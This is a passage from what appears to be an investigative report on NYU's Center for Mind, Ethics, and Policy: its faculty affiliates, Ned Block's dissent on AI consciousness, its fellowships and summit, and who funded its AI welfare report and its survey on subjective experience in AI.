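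In February 2026, NYU filed the advertisement for the part-time position under Environmental Studies in Arts and Science. This is more direct evidence of where the center sits within the university than any of NYU's directories provide.

### The faculty affiliates

The nine faculty affiliates come from a much wider range of fields than the staff. Ned Block and David Chalmers are philosophers who also have appointments in neural science. S. Matthew Liao and Claudia Passos-Ferreira are bioethicists, and César Rodríguez-Garavito and Katrina Wyman are law professors. Joshua Lewis teaches marketing and studies decisions with large effects on wellbeing, and Sam Bowman has appointments in linguistics, data science and computer science. Becca Franks, the animal welfare scientist, is the only affiliate from the center's own department.

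The list of affiliates has barely changed since 2022. Luke Roelofs, a philosopher of mind, is no longer on it, and Rodríguez-Garavito, who writes about human rights and the rights of nature, has joined. Both changes predate the older staff page, so the affiliates have probably been the same since the center opened. Roelofs and Sebo published a paper together in May 2024 on how to count a pleasure or pain that belongs to two minds at once, so Roelofs's departure does not seem to reflect a falling-out.

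Affiliates do not seem to have fixed duties. Chalmers and Lewis have written papers with Sebo, while the center lists Passos-Ferreira's articles on whether newborns are conscious among its publications, labeled "affiliate publication".

Bowman's entry on the page is out of date. It describes him as an NYU professor who worked at Anthropic during a sabbatical in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that his work there ended in 2023. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) calls him an AI safety research lead at Anthropic and quotes his argument, made in a personal capacity, that the company should prepare to make commitments on AI welfare. Sebo therefore knew about Bowman's later position, and the old wording is more likely due to neglect than concealment. Someone updated Franks's entry after she took over the Animal Studies master's program but left Bowman's unchanged.

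### Ned Block's disagreement with Sebo

In October 2026 Block, with Seth and Tononi, published the center's most prominent internal dissent, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026). They first argue that intelligence and consciousness are different, so a system's intelligence is not evidence that it feels anything. People tend to see a mind in a chatbot because it writes fluently, but not in AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Second, they challenge computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Their third argument draws on theories that tie consciousness to what a system is physically made of.

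The second and third arguments bear directly on the case for AI welfare. Long and colleagues argue there is a realistic chance that certain computational features are enough for consciousness, and that some AI systems will have those features by around 2035. One such feature is the shared workspace that global workspace theory describes. If computational functionalism is false, a system could have all of these features without being conscious.

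Sebo needs to show only that functionalism has a non-negligible chance of being true, so even people who think AI consciousness is unlikely could accept his conclusion. Long and colleagues quote Seth's 2023 statement that it is "unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether". Seth's position in 2026 is harder to reconcile with Sebo's. Mitchell quotes Seth and his two *Nature* co-authors as calling consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least in today's kind of digital hardware. They also worry that concern for AI will draw attention away from humans and other animals. Long and colleagues agree that wrongly attributing interests to AI could do grave harm, so the two sides disagree mostly about how likely each mistake is and what to do in the meantime. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* also has a second argument, based on robust agency, that would still apply if Block were right about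 consciousness.

The first of the three arguments seems the weakest. Fleming points out that Seth and his co-authors define intelligence so broadly that it includes performing any function. No ability a scientist could measure would then count as evidence of consciousness, however closely it resembled consciousness in humans. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect the other two arguments.

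An earlier paper by Block is perhaps more awkward for CMEP, because it bears on the center's choice to study both insects and AI. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, Block argued that views on which AI systems can be conscious are opposed to views on which simple animals can be. Roughly, insects are more likely to be conscious if biology is essential, while AI systems are more likely to be conscious if only sophisticated computation is required. Sebo could reply that he takes both possibilities seriously because he is uncertain which kind of theory is right, but he would then have less reason to expect both groups to matter.

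Block was still on the list of affiliates in June 2026, after that earlier paper. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program had also hosted skeptics before it became a center. In fall 2023 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued there that nervous systems are special and that a conscious artificial mind would probably have to be more like a brain than many people suppose.

### Fellows, the 2022 award and the summit

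The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy (CMEP) does not appear to have any fellows of its own, since it lists no fellowship among its current or past opportunities. The closest equivalent was the MEP Program's 2022 award for early-career researchers.

PhD students and faculty who had finished their doctorates in 2017 or later could apply for the award with a recent paper on animal or AI consciousness. The five winners were Rose Guingrich, Ali Ladak, Leonard Dung, Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad. They presented their work at an NYU workshop that the Center for Bioethics co-sponsored. The prizes totaled $2,500, excluding travel, and the announcement did not name a funder. The award was a one-time prize and did not include a salary or continuing position at NYU.

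Fellows from other organizations work on CMEP's projects. In early 2026 the center started three projects with the Future Impact Group, which runs its own research fellowship, on embodiment, research ethics and how to tell one digital mind from another. It started two more, on legal personhood and economic rights for AI, through SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Sebo and Sims are among the mentors for both SPAR projects. These arrangements give the center extra researchers without adding staff, which may partly explain how such a small team runs so many projects.

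The digital sentience fellowships are also separate. Longview Philanthropy announced them in 2025 as part of its Digital Sentience Consortium, a collaboration with the two donors to CMEP's endowment, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The consortium also offered fellowships for people changing careers and funding for applied projects. All three had a July 9 deadline.

The research fellowships last one or two years and are mainly for people with doctorates in technical fields, although Longview Philanthropy also considered legal scholars and social scientists. A fellow can receive the money through a university or directly, as a stipend of $80,000 to $125,000 a year. CMEP's only stated role is to host the annual Mind, Ethics, and Policy Summit, to which every fellow is invited. Longview can refer a fellow to a host institution, which could be CMEP, but there is no sign that CMEP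 has hosted one. The Navigation Fund has since transferred its part of this work to the Astera Institute, which also funds neuroscience research on consciousness, so CMEP may have to approach a different organization for more AI funding.

The center scheduled its 2026 summit for April 10 and 11 in New York, on topics covering nearly its whole mission. The Digital Minds Newsletter had called it the field's "next major event". The newsletter is not a disinterested source, because its editors include Saad, one of the 2022 award winners, and Lucius Caviola, who has written papers with Sebo.

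This summit is different from the Brooks Animal Law Student Summit, which the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy (CMEP) planned to host in November 2025 with support from two law school groups, the Guarini Center and the More-Than-Human Life Program. CMEP has also worked with other universities. One of its first events as a center was an October 2024 conference on animals and equality, which it co-sponsored with Duke University's Center for Law, Economics and Public Policy. Matthew Adler of the Duke center organized the conference, and the sponsors paid for up to three nights' accommodation for each speaker.

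### Two joint projects and who paid for them

The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy contributes "funding, authorship, or both" to research ranging from a paper that Sebo wrote alone to a large survey with several funders. The center also calls its joint projects "co-sponsored", but as with its events, this does not necessarily mean that every sponsor paid.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* is linked to CMEP by authorship, but there is no clear evidence that the center funded it directly. Four of its ten authors were at NYU: Sebo, Sims, Chalmers and Jacob Pfau. Three had worked on it at Eleos AI, the report's co-sponsor, and one of them, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic in fall 2024, shortly before it was published. Long and colleagues thanked Fogel for administrative support and Anthropic for funding the initial research. CMEP therefore contributed at least staff time, and Eleos presumably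 did too, but it is unclear whether either paid other costs or whether any of Anthropic's money went through NYU.

Anthropic thus helped pay for a report with recommendations for AI companies. The authors disclosed this, and their recommendations would create work for Anthropic as well as its competitors. But Anthropic was already more interested in AI welfare than most AI companies, and may have welcomed a report urging the others to follow. The funding is a reason to read the recommendations with some care, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic shaped them.

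For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and the US public whether AI systems have or will have subjective experience, and how people should treat such systems. Sebo proposed the survey and helped design it and obtain its funding. He, Chalmers and Lewis were among the co-authors. The median AI researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, so their answers may not represent the field, although the invitation did not reveal the topic.

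CMEP's website gives the sample as 635 AI researchers and 838 US participants, but the current version of the paper reports 582 and 825. Of the 13 US participants left out, 12 failed an attention check and one left before reaching it. The paper does not explain why it has fewer researchers. It may use a stricter rule for whom to count, since the 582 are those who completed at least the first question.

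The website lists CMEP, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Global Risk Behavioral Lab as co-sponsors. The paper's funding statement lists CMEP, Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism. Only CMEP is on both lists. The Centre for the Governance of AI employed Noemi Dreksler, who managed the project, so it probably contributed her time rather than a grant.

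Dreksler and colleagues do not say how much each of the three funders contributed. Each of the 582 AI researchers received a $50 voucher, for a total of about $29,000, and the public sample and staff time would have added to the cost. Even a third of the voucher total would have been a noticeable expense for a program of this size.

The survey ran from May 8 to May 30, 2024, and the MEP Program announced its endowment the next day. Unless CMEP paid only for later work, such as the analysis, its share of the survey's funding probably came from money the program already had. If so, the program had a research budget before the endowment could have paid out anything, and whoever provided that still-unexplained money also helped fund the survey.
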